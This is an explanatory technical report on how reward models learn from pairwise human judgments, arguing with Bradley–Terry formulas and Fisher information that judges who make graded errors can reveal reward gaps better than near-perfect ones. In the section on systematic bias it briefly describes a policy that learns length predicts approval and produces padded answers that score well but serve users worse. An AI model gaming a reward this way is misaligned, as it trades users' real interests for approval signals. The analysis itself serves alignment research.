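# Why noisier human judges can teach a reward model more than near-perfect ones

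## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what counts as a noisy judge

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a possible answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on human judgments, usually by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then use its scores in place of human approval when they train a language model or choose among its outputs. This report uses "judge" for anyone who compares answers, including those the literature calls annotators, raters, labelers or teachers. In the standard mathematical account of how people choose, a judge's mistakes provide information that a flawless record doesn't, so a reward model can sometimes learn more from a judge who makes mistakes than from one who hardly ever does.

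### From comparisons to scores

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers. They then collect comparisons between model outputs and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the "policy", to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The second stage uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when the goal is something like tone or politeness.

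Developers now use other signals alongside human comparisons. In mathematics and coding, they can often check an answer automatically. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models built on preferences apply broadly but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. People are still paid to judge answers, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers. Switching signals does not remove the underlying difficulty, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as deciding "what you reward and how much".

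To learn from a comparison, a reward model needs an assumption about how judges choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write Δ for the reward gap, the true difference in value between answers A and B. The model makes the chance of preferring A depend on Δ alone, through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Since some judges follow the gap more closely than others, researchers often add a parameter β for each judge:

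P(A preferred) = σ(βΔ)

They call β the rationality parameter, or inverse temperature. A judge with β = 0 flips a coin. As β grows toward infinity, the judge stops making errors. In between, β and Δ together set how often the judge picks the worse answer:

| | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 48% | 38% | 18% |
| β = 1 | 45% | 27% | 5% |
| β = 5 | 27% | 0.7% | about 1 in 3 million |

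The 27% appears twice because only the product βΔ matters. A less noisy judge facing a small reward gap and a noisier judge facing a larger one can have the same choice probabilities, so choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning some comparisons whose true reward gap is already known.

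Papers define β and "perfect" differently. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates rewards and crowdworkers' reliability together, with β running from −1 (an adversary who tends to pick the worse item) through 0 (a spammer) to 1 (a perfect worker). Even a perfect worker in this sense picks the worse item 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1.

Fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on differences in score. Training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons, where r is the model's score. Most pipelines treat every judge as having β = 1. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes no probability. The model therefore learns how far apart two answers to the same prompt are, but not whether either is good in absolute terms.

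### What a perfect record hides

Suppose a judge who never errs compares A with B 100 times, each time afresh, and picks A every time. We can tell from this record that A is better but not by how much, because the judge would pick A every time whether it were slightly or vastly better.

A second judge, with β = 1, picks A 73 times out of 100. We can estimate the gap between A and B from how often this judge makes mistakes. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the gap is about 1. If the gap were 3, the judge would pick A about 95 times, and if it were 0.2, about 55 times.

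In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) report that querying a less rational teacher can often be more informative. Liu and colleagues make the corresponding statistical point that comparisons with nearly certain outcomes add little Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity.

With the 73–27 record, the training loss is smallest when the two scores differ by about 1, and training settles there. With the 100–0 record, the loss has no minimum, because pushing the scores further apart always lowers it. The judge's choices then determine only which response should score higher. The size of the gap depends on when training stops, on any penalty for large scores, and on what the model has learned from other pairs.

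The example depends on two conditions. First, the learner needs the correct value of β, which Barnett and colleagues assume it has. If the second judge's β is really 2, the same 73 votes imply a gap of 0.5. Second, the learner needs more than one comparison of the same pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that real preference datasets typically hold a single comparison for any given pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. A learner can then estimate frequencies only by pooling different pairs that there is reason to treat as related.

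### Four things that go by the name of noise

The second judge's errors were useful because they became rarer as the gap grew. Much of what researchers call noise in preference data doesn't follow this pattern.

**Graded noise** is the noise in the Bradley–Terry model, where errors are most common when the two options are close in utility. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates it by raising the model's temperature, which is the same as lowering β, and treats it as more realistic than flipping labels uniformly. The drift-diffusion model from psychology may explain why people err this way. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence over time and answers once the total reaches a threshold b in favor of either option. The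 evidence drifts toward the better option at a speed v equal to the difference in utility. The chance of a correct answer is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2b, so in this model a judge with a higher β waits for more evidence before answering.

A judge's error rate doesn't always reflect how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum compare removing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Judges would choose each improvement nearly 100% of the time, so the formula assigns them similar gaps, though one matters far more. Part of the problem is that choice rates near 100% carry little information about the size of the gap, which a noisier judge would fix. But more noise doesn't help if the judge's errors depend on how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters, because the error rate then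 measures visibility. Graded noise helps a reward model only if errors become less frequent as the difference in value grows.

**Random flips** occur at the same rate however large the gap in reward between the two options. They can happen when a distracted judge clicks the wrong button or someone tampers with the stored labels. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated teachers for reinforcement learning, includes a "mistake" teacher that knows the true reward exactly but reverses 10% of its answers. This teacher picks the better option 90% of the time whether the gap is tiny or enormous, so its answers carry no more information about the size of the gap than a perfect judge's would.

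Flips can also occur alongside graded noise. If a judge follows the formula and then reverses a fraction ε of the answers, the chance of recording A becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(βΔ), which cannot exceed 1 − ε. The 2023 survey describes a version in which the judge follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random, which limits the chance to 95%. A learner that ignores this limit will take a few random errors on an easy pair as evidence that the pair was close. The distinction between flips and graded errors is not always clear. For example, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models flips whose probability depends on the content of the pair.

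**Systematic bias** pushes errors in one direction. The common faults of preference data listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include that longer answers look more helpful and that fluent wrong answers win comparisons. Lee and colleagues' "myopic" teacher watches clips of a simulated robot and gives more weight to later steps. The weight shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each step back from the end of the clip, so an event ten steps before the end counts for about a third of its true value.

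Suppose a concise answer is better than a padded one by 1, but a judge with β = 1 unconsciously credits the padding with 2. The judge prefers the padded answer with probability σ(1), or 73% of the time, so the learner infers that the padded answer is better by 1. Collecting 10,000 comparisons instead of 100 only makes this wrong estimate more precise. Zhao describes how a reward model trained on such judgments can learn that length predicts approval, which leads the policy to produce needlessly long answers that score well but serve users worse.

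**Differences of taste** can be mistaken for errors when votes are pooled. If one reader consistently prefers detail and another consistently prefers brevity, their combined votes can look like those of a single inconsistent judge. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that pooled votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly when each judge is perfectly consistent but evaluates answers with a personal bias drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. A good fit to the formula therefore does not show whether the votes came from one inconsistent judge or from consistent judges with different tastes.

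The difference matters when estimating how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 73 people in 100 always choose A and 27 always choose B. A learner who treats them as one judge with β = 1 infers a utility gap of 1 in favor of A. But if the 73 prefer A by only 0.1 each and the 27 prefer B by 2 each, average utility favors B by about 0.47. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the single reward model produced by such pooling as the utility of a "mythical user" who need not resemble anyone. The problem does not fully go away when each person's choices are noisy in a way that reflects the size of their preference. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that single answers from many people reveal whether the average of σ(βΔ) exceeds one half, but the quantity of interest is the average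 of Δ.

The claim that noisier judges can teach a reward model more concerns graded noise. Random flips, shared biases and pooled tastes also raise the measured rate of disagreement, but they don't supply the information that graded noise does. Any real dataset probably contains all four. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates such a mixture by applying graded noise, independent flips and myopia to users with different tastes. Given only the labels from a simulation like that, a learner could not determine from the amount of disagreement how much of it came from graded noise.

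### Where order is enough and where magnitude counts

None of this matters for best-of-N selection, a common use of reward models that needs only a ranking. A language model writes N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the result depends only on the ranks of the scores, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 select the same answer as scores of 1, 2 and 300. The order near the top must be correct, because with 64 candidates, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A judge who reliably separates excellent answers from very good ones is therefore valuable here, even without revealing by how much they differ.

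Training a policy is another matter. Developers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, typically the fine-tuned model they started from. With r for the reward and τ for the strength of the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r/τ)

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At τ = 1, a reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds in favor of the better one by about 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 20. If the reference policy produced the two equally often, the trained policy would produce the better one 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, even though the answers are ranked the same way in both. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, starts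 from the same formula, so it also depends on the size of the gaps.

Part of this dependence is harmless, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ, which developers tune anyway. But no choice of τ can correct a reward model that gets the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards wrong, for example by giving a stylistic improvement the same increase in reward as the removal of a dangerous error. The order of the rewards matters more than the gaps only when τ is very small. Zhao notes that as τ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference policy can produce, much as best-of-N does with a large N.

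The size of the gaps between scores also affects how fast a policy trains. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that rank every pair correctly but give nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to produce. Training with such a model produces very small gradients, so the policy improves slowly. They proved a lower bound on training time that grows as the inverse cube root of the variance in reward, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one that spreads its scores further apart.

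Magnitude matters most when a change helps some prompts and hurts others. Suppose an update to a language model improves its answers by 1 on 60% of prompts and worsens them by 3 on the other 40%. A judge who never errs prefers the update on 60% of prompts, so a developer who counts wins would release it. But average reward changes by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no algorithm can always select the best available model if it sees only which response is better. In their example, one model wins on two prompts out of three through small gains worth 0.2 each, while its rival fixes a medical error worth 100.

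Their theorem concerns judgments that reveal only order. Gölz and colleagues explain that choices with graded noise avoid this limit in principle, because a learner given enough repeated Bradley–Terry choices from one person could recover that person's utilities up to a constant. Even a simple vote count changes when the judge makes errors. A judge with β = 1 prefers the update on 73% of the prompts it improves but on only 5% of those it harms, so the update gets 46 votes in 100 and correctly loses. With a sharper judge, at β = 2, it gets 53 votes and wrongly wins, as it does with an error-free judge. However, the noisier judge's correct result takes more votes to establish. About 100 votes are enough to distinguish the error-free judge's 60–40 split from an even one, while distinguishing 46% from an even split takes more than 500.

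## What one comparison reveals: the Fisher information argument

The number of answers a learner needs to measure a reward gap depends on the judge. Fisher information quantifies this dependence by measuring how strongly the probability of an observation changes when the unknown quantity changes. If A is the better option, a perfect judge picks it every time, whether the gap is 1 or 3, so those answers carry no Fisher information about the gap's size.

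To calculate the Fisher information, I(Δ), we differentiate the log probability of the judge's answer with respect to the gap Δ. The derivative has one value if the judge picks A and another if the judge picks B. At the true gap, its average is zero and its variance is I(Δ).

Information adds up over independent answers, so n answers to the same question carry n × I(Δ). No unbiased estimate of the gap can have a variance below 1/(n × I(Δ)), a limit called the Cramér–Rao bound. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the gap that makes the observed answers most probable, gets close to this limit when n is large. Its standard error, or typical distance from the true gap, is then about 1/√(n × I(Δ)).

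### Deriving the formula

Let C be 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if the judge picks B. The judge picks A with probability p = σ(βΔ), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

1. The log-probability of the answer is C log p + (1 − C) log(1 − p).
2. The logistic function has the derivative σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so a small increase in the gap raises p at the rate βp(1 − p).
3. Differentiating the expression in step 1 with this rate gives Cβ(1 − p) − (1 − C)βp, which simplifies to β(C − p).
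4. The variance of C is p(1 − p), and multiplying C by β multiplies its variance by β². Therefore

I(Δ) = β²p(1 − p)

In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves the same formula for human comparisons of AI outputs. For a reward with many parameters, the factor p(1 − p) stays and a matrix of feature differences replaces β².

As the judge becomes sharper, β² grows and, for any gap other than zero, p(1 − p) shrinks. An extra unit of gap raises the log odds of choosing A by β, so a larger β means the judge is more responsive to the gap. The other factor, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the answer is. It is at most 1/4, when the judge is equally likely to pick either option, and approaches zero as the answer becomes certain.

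At β = 0 the judge flips a coin. The answers are as unpredictable as they can be, but the gap doesn't affect them, so the information is zero. Xing uses this case to show that an even split of votes doesn't necessarily mark the most informative comparisons, contrary to a common intuition. An even split can also come from a judge who didn't notice the difference at all. When β is small, the information is about β²/4, so doubling β quadruples it.

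As β grows without limit, the information approaches zero again. For a positive gap Δ, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−βΔ), which eventually outweighs the growth of β². With a gap of 1 and β = 10, β² is 100 but p(1 − p) is only about 0.000045, so their product is about 0.0045.

Test designers use the same formula for exam questions, where it is easy to misread. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which applies it to reasoning tasks for language models, states that doubling a question's "discrimination", the counterpart of β, quadruples the information, which is right if the chance of a correct answer stays the same. If the gap stays the same instead, the chance changes too, and doubling β from 5 to 10 at a gap of 1 reduces the information by a factor of 37.

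### The most informative judge is right 92% of the time

Since the information is zero at both extremes, it must peak somewhere between them. Write x for βΔ and hold the gap fixed. The information is then x²p(1 − p)/Δ². The logarithm of x²p(1 − p) has the derivative 2/x + 1 − 2p, which is zero when

x(2p − 1) = 2

The solution is x ≈ 2.4, where p ≈ 0.917, so the most informative judge for a given pair picks the better answer about 92% of the time.

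How informative a judge's label is depends on the pair being compared. The best β is 2.4/Δ, which is 12 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.8 for a gap of 3, so no single β is best for a dataset that contains both. The peak information per label is about 0.44/Δ², so estimating a gap to within 10% of its size takes at least 228 labels, whatever the gap or the judge.

The next table shows how many labels a learner needs for a standard error of 0.1 when the gap is 1. The number is 1/(0.1² × I), or 100/I.

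| β | Judge picks the better answer | Information per label | Labels needed | Errors expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 1,702 | 643 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 | 137 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 228 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 602 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,028 | 1 |

A judge who is wrong more than a quarter of the time (β = 1) needs fewer labels here than a judge who is wrong once in 150 (β = 5). The β = 1 judge needs as many labels as a judge at about β = 4.7, who is right 99.1% of the time. The peak is fairly flat, and any β between 2 and 3 takes fewer than 250 labels. But more noise isn't always better, since a judge at β = 0.5 needs nearly three times as many labels as one at β = 5.

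These figures are large-sample approximations, and the approximation is poor in the last row. At β = 10, the expected number of labeling errors in 22,028 labels is one. There is a 37% chance of no errors, which makes the estimated gap infinite. One error gives an estimate of 1.00, two give 0.93 and three give 0.89. An average error of 0.1 in the estimate doesn't describe this distribution well. The figure for β = 2.4 is much more reliable because it is based on about 19 labeling errors.

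The counts also assume that β is known and that every label costs the same. More labels on the same pair cannot make up for an unknown β.

### Why one label is not enough

Fisher information, such as the value of 0.197 per label, describes how well a learner can refine an estimate that is already roughly right. A learner who has no idea which answer is better cannot infer the size of the gap from a single label, whatever the judge's β. If A and B are equally likely to be better, the judge picks A half the time whether the gap is 1 or 3.

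Xing measured how much information a choice carries, using data from a visual task in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the bars' distances from the target is known. One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap (which bar was closer and by how much), but 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap alone.

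A learner can estimate the size of the gap from how often repeated answers agree. Two independent answers from a judge with β = 1 match 61% of the time when the gap is 1 and 91% of the time when it is 3. Graded noise therefore helps only a learner who has repeated answers or related pairs to pool.

### Near-ties and the total amount of information

So far the gap has been 1. When the two answers are almost equally good, a judge with a larger β gives more information. At a gap of zero, p is one half for every β, so the information is β²/4, and a judge with β = 5 gives 25 times as much as a judge with β = 1.

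The table below gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 at several gaps. The smallest and largest entries again show only the pattern, because the approximation fails when there are very few labels or very few errors.

| | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 1,600 | 1,604 | 1,702 | 2,682 |
| β = 1 | 400 | 404 | 509 | 2,213 |
| β = 2.4 | 69 | 74 | 228 | about 23,000 |
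| β = 5 | 16 | 20 | 602 | about 13 million |

The judge at β = 0.5 is only modestly informative at any gap. The judge at β = 5 is extremely informative about close pairs but gives almost no information about the size of wide gaps. The judge at β = 1 becomes more informative than the judge at β = 5 once the gap exceeds about 0.96.

The total information over all possible gaps is β. As shown in step 2 of the derivation, p rises at the rate βp(1 − p) as the gap increases. The information, β²p(1 − p), is β times that rate. Since p rises from 0 to 1 as the gap runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, the area under the information curve is β times 1. A judge with β = 5 therefore provides five times the total information of a judge with β = 1.

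For the sharper judge, that total is concentrated in a narrow range of gaps. Half of the area lies within 1.1/β of zero, where p is between 25% and 75%, and 90% lies within 2.9/β. These limits are 1.1 and 2.9 for β = 1, and 0.11 and 0.29 for β = 10. On pairs with wider gaps, the β = 10 judge's answers are almost entirely predictable.

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) grades exam questions by their total information, defined as the area under a question's information curve over all skill levels. By the argument above, this total equals the question's discrimination. A total like this always ranks sharper judges higher, which is the wrong ranking for some purposes. If gaps of all sizes are equally common in a dataset, the sharper judge supplies more information on average, but almost all of it comes from near-ties. Precise knowledge of near-ties leaves the wide gaps unmeasured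 unless the reward model can apply what it learned from one pair to another.

### For order alone, sharper is never worse

A learner who only wants to know which answer is better has an easier task, and here noise has no advantage. Suppose the gap is either δ or −δ and the learner must decide which. Xing measures how well one label separates the two possibilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are:

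D = βδ × tanh(βδ/2)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so D always increases with β. When δ = 1, D is 0.46 at β = 1 and 4.93 at β = 5. Xing proves that a learner needs at least 2(1 − 2α)²/D labels to keep its probability of error at or below α. For a gap of 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, this minimum is more than 320 labels at β = 1 and about 14 at β = 5.

This bound is only a lower limit. With a gap of 1, it is 4 labels for the β = 1 judge, but a majority vote needs 11 of that judge's labels to be right 95% of the time. Reaching the same accuracy takes more than 40 labels from the β = 0.5 judge, 3 from the β = 2.4 judge, and 1 from the β = 5 judge.

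The majority vote proves that a sharper judge is never worse, which a falling lower limit alone does not. For every gap, a higher β makes each vote more likely to be correct, so a majority of the same odd number of votes is also more likely to be correct. On this argument, a developer who will use the reward model only to pick the best of several answers has no reason to prefer the noisier judge.

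These label counts differ greatly from those in the first table. At a gap of 1, it takes one label from the judge at β = 5 to determine which answer is better, but 602 to measure the size of the gap. For the judge at β = 1, it takes 11 labels to determine the better answer and 509 to measure the gap. Most of the labels used to measure a gap are therefore collected after there are already enough to tell which answer is better.

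### Why this doesn't contradict the rule about corrupted data

Corrupting data cannot add information about what the data measure. The first table seems to break this basic rule of statistics, because a noisier judge looks like a perfect judge with corrupted answers.

Suppose someone wants to turn a perfect judge's answers into those of a judge with β = 1. They must reverse 27% of the answers if the gap is 1, but only 5% if it is 3. The perfect judge answers "A" every time in both cases, so the answers don't show which percentage to use. Producing the noisier judge's answers therefore requires already knowing the gap. The rule covers only corruption by someone who doesn't know the gap, so it doesn't apply here.

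David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gave this reasoning its general form. Blackwell calls one experiment "sufficient" for another if we can reproduce the second experiment's results by randomizing the results of the first, without knowing the true state of the world. He proved that a sufficient experiment is at least as useful for every decision, and that the converse holds when there are only two possible states. The equivalence also holds more generally. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states it in terms of signals, where one signal is at least as informative as another if extra randomization can turn the first into the second.

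Goel and DeGroot (1979) showed in *Comparison of Experiments and Information Measures* that a randomized copy can't carry more Fisher information than the original at any value of the unknown quantity. At a gap of 1, the judge at β = 1 has more information than the judge at β = 5 (0.197 against 0.166), so the noisier judge's answers are not a randomized copy of the sharper judge's. At a gap of zero, the sharper judge has more (6.25 against 0.25), so the sharper judge's answers are not a randomized copy of the noisier judge's either, and neither judge is better for every purpose.

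When only the order is in doubt, the noisier judge's answers can be simulated from the sharper judge's. Suppose the gap must be either 1 or −1. Reversing about 27% of the β = 5 judge's answers at random turns them into those of a β = 1 judge. The percentage is the same for both gaps, so this works without knowing which gap is correct. In this two-state problem, the noisier judge is therefore a corrupted version of the sharper one, so noise never helps with order.

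An example in Blackwell's paper shows that an arbitrarily small change can destroy this relation. He considers a yes-or-no experiment with three possible states, in which the chances of "yes" are 0, one half and 1. A perfect judge who tosses a coin on exact ties fits this description, with the states "A is worse", "A and B are tied" and "A is better". Blackwell found that this experiment is more informative than another yes-or-no experiment only if the other's middle probability lies exactly halfway between its outer two.

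For a judge with β = 1 and possible gaps of −1, 0 and 1, the chances of picking A are 27%, 50% and 73%. The middle chance is exactly halfway between the other two, so the perfect judge is more informative. If the largest gap is 3 instead of 1, the chances are 27%, 50% and 95%. The middle chance is now below the halfway point of 61%, and the perfect judge no longer dominates. The only change is that the nonzero gaps now differ in size as well as direction.

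### Noise before the comparison and noise after it

The helpful noise acts like a random error added to the gap Δ as the judge perceives it. The judge then reports, without fail, whether the perceived gap is above or below zero. If the added error follows a logistic distribution with scale 1/β, the judge picks A with probability σ(βΔ), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. Because the noise enters before the comparison, it overturns narrow gaps more often than wide ones, which makes the judge's errors graded.

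Engineers deliberately add noise in one-bit compressed sensing, where a device takes many measurements of a signal and keeps only whether each is positive or negative. Doubling the signal changes none of the signs, so they contain no information about its overall size. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) explains that adding random noise before the device takes the sign, a technique called dithering, makes the size recoverable. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) still presents dithering as the way to recover the size.

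The parallel with human judges is close but not exact. An engineer generates the dither and can use its exact values to reconstruct the signal, but a learner never sees the random errors in a judge's perception. Each human answer is therefore less informative than a dithered measurement, though the method still works. According to *Binary Iterative Hard Thresholding Converges with Optimal Number of Measurements* (2022), assuming a particular noise distribution, such as a Gaussian, is enough to help estimate the signal's size. For a judge, the equivalent is assuming the logistic formula and the right β.

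The same literature suggests an objection to the case for noisy judges. Noise makes a yes-or-no answer depend on the size of the gap between A and B, but a moving threshold does this more efficiently. Suppose a perfect judge could say whether A is better than B by more than some chosen amount. If the gap is between 0 and 4, the learner would ask about 2, then about 1 or 3, and so on. Five answers would narrow the gap to an interval of 0.125, while the best noisy judge needs hundreds of labels to do about as well. The advantage of noise therefore comes from the format of the standard question, which asks only which of the two is better and so always puts the threshold at zero.

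Random flips happen after the comparison, at a rate ε that does not depend on the gap. Someone could add them without knowing the gap, so they can only destroy information about it. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a mixture of verified preference labels and less reliable labels that the model generates itself. To find out how useful the less reliable labels are, they prove that random flips leave at most (1 − 2ε)² of the original Fisher information. With 10% of answers flipped, at most 64% remains, and with 20% flipped, at most 36%.

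Their proof also gives the exact loss. Write q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p for the chance that the record shows A after flipping. The remaining share of the information is

(1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

The first part appears because the recorded answers are only 1 − 2ε times as sensitive to the gap, and information depends on the square of that sensitivity. The second part appears because flipping makes those answers more variable. At an exact tie, p and q are both one half, so the second part is 1 and the loss is no worse than the limit, but on easy pairs the loss is much worse.

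When 10% of labels are flipped at random and the gap is 1, labels from the judge at β = 1 keep 58% of their information, so the learner needs 872 labels instead of 509. Labels from the judge at β = 5 keep only 4.5%, so it needs about 13,300 instead of 602. The judge at β = 5 makes a genuine error about once in 150 answers, and the learner has to detect that rate among many more accidental flips. Xu and colleagues count N labels with flip rate ε as equivalent to N(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. That estimate is fair for close pairs but far too high for a sharp judge on easy pairs.

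So random flips are useless in themselves, but when they are present, the most informative judge has more graded noise. With 10% flips, the most informative judge for a gap of 1 has a β of about 1.8 instead of 2.4, and would pick the better answer 86% of the time before any flipping. Even this judge needs 546 labels, more than twice as many as the best judge needed without flips.

All of this assumes that the learner knows how often flips occur. If it ignores them, it will underestimate the gap, and by more with a sharper judge. In the example above, where the true gap is 1, the records from the judge at β = 1 would show A preferred 68% of the time, and the learner would estimate a gap of 0.78. The records from the judge at β = 5 would show A preferred 89% of the time. The learner expects this judge to make almost no errors at a gap of 1, so it would estimate a gap of only 0.43.

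## From one pair to a whole reward function

Real preference datasets rarely contain the same pair twice, so a reward model can learn how much better one answer is than another only by pooling comparisons of different answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers have N/2 labels. How well pooling works and whether the judge's noise still helps depend on the form of the reward function.

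### A separate score for every answer

The most flexible reward function is a list with one independent score per answer. Even then, comparing one pair gives information about other pairs that share an answer with it. If A is better than C by 3 and better than B by 0.2, then B is better than C by 2.8, even if nobody compared those two. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use this kind of inference to argue that the strength of a preference helps a learner predict order as well as magnitude.

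A perfect judge's comparisons give only a ranking of the answers, so any scores in the right order fit them. Maximizing the likelihood then pushes the gaps between scores to infinity. L. R. Ford's *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* (1957) gives the exact condition for avoiding this. Finite maximum-likelihood scores exist, and are unique up to a constant added to all of them, if and only if every split of the answers into two groups gives each group at least one win against the other.

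Suppose one group never loses to the rest. Raising all its scores by the same amount makes every result between the groups more probable and leaves the probabilities of comparisons within each group unchanged, so no finite set of scores maximizes the likelihood. If the groups were never compared with each other, raising the scores doesn't change the likelihood, and the data don't determine how far apart the groups' scores are.

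A perfect judge's comparisons always violate Ford's condition, because the best answer never loses. A nearly perfect judge's comparisons often violate it too. For three answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the maximum-likelihood scores are finite 98% of the time when a judge with β = 1 compares each pair 10 times, but only 24% of the time when a judge with β = 5 compares each pair 100 times.

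If each answer in a dataset appears only once, no pair is connected to any other, so Ford's condition fails however noisy the judge is. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* cites a lower bound on the order of N log N random comparisons for estimating N separate scores. Public leaderboards of language models easily meet that bound, with 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models in the paper's example, but reward-model datasets do not.

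When answers appear in several comparisons, a sharp judge can measure a wide gap by comparing the answers in between. Suppose A is better than B by 3 and we want to estimate that gap with a standard error of 0.1. Comparing the two directly takes about 2,200 labels from a judge with β = 1 and about 13 million from a judge with β = 5. But if five other answers lie between A and B at intervals of 0.5, the β = 5 judge can compare neighbors, making 7.6% errors on each pair, and the learner can add up the six estimated gaps. This takes about 340 labels per pair, or 2,050 in total.

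That is as few as the best possible noisy judge needs for the direct comparison. Any judge can reach this minimum with a chain whose steps are 2.4/β. Noise therefore helps on wide gaps only when no suitable answers lie in between, or when nobody compares them.

### What unlimited comparisons can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited comparisons. In its setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each transition (a state, an action and the next state) earns a reward. A judge compares stretches of behavior by their total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. The stretches are either fragments of any finite length or complete trajectories, which start in an initial state and never end.

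A judge with "Boltzmann" noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these totals. A noiseless judge always reports the correct order, including exact ties. The theorems are as follows:

| Judge | Compares | What the comparisons determine |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Possible fragments | The reward, except on impossible transitions |
| Boltzmann | Possible complete trajectories | The reward, up to k-initial potential shaping and changes on unreachable transitions |
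| Noiseless | Possible fragments | Never more than the reward up to positive scaling; never less than the reward up to zero-preserving monotonic transformations; impossible transitions stay free |
| Noiseless | Possible complete trajectories | At most the reward up to k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and changes on unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless | Gambles over complete trajectories | The reward, up to exactly those three kinds of change |

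Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each transition's reward, where Φ is a function of the state. "K-initial" means that Φ has the same value k in every initial state, so the total reward of every complete trajectory shifts by the same constant. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation can change rewards in any way that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero.

The first theorem has a short proof. Let the judge compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose total is zero. If the judge prefers the transition with probability p, its reward is

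R = (1/β) × log(p/(1 − p))

As with a single pair, a learner who doesn't know β recovers the reward only up to scale.

How much a judge's noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove this with two examples. The first has one state and two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + γ in total, the same as taking the second action once. The perfect judge reports a tie, which fixes the ratio between the two rewards and leaves only their scale unknown. In the second example, one transition earns a positive reward and the only other transition earns zero. No comparison produces an informative tie, so the positive reward could be any size.

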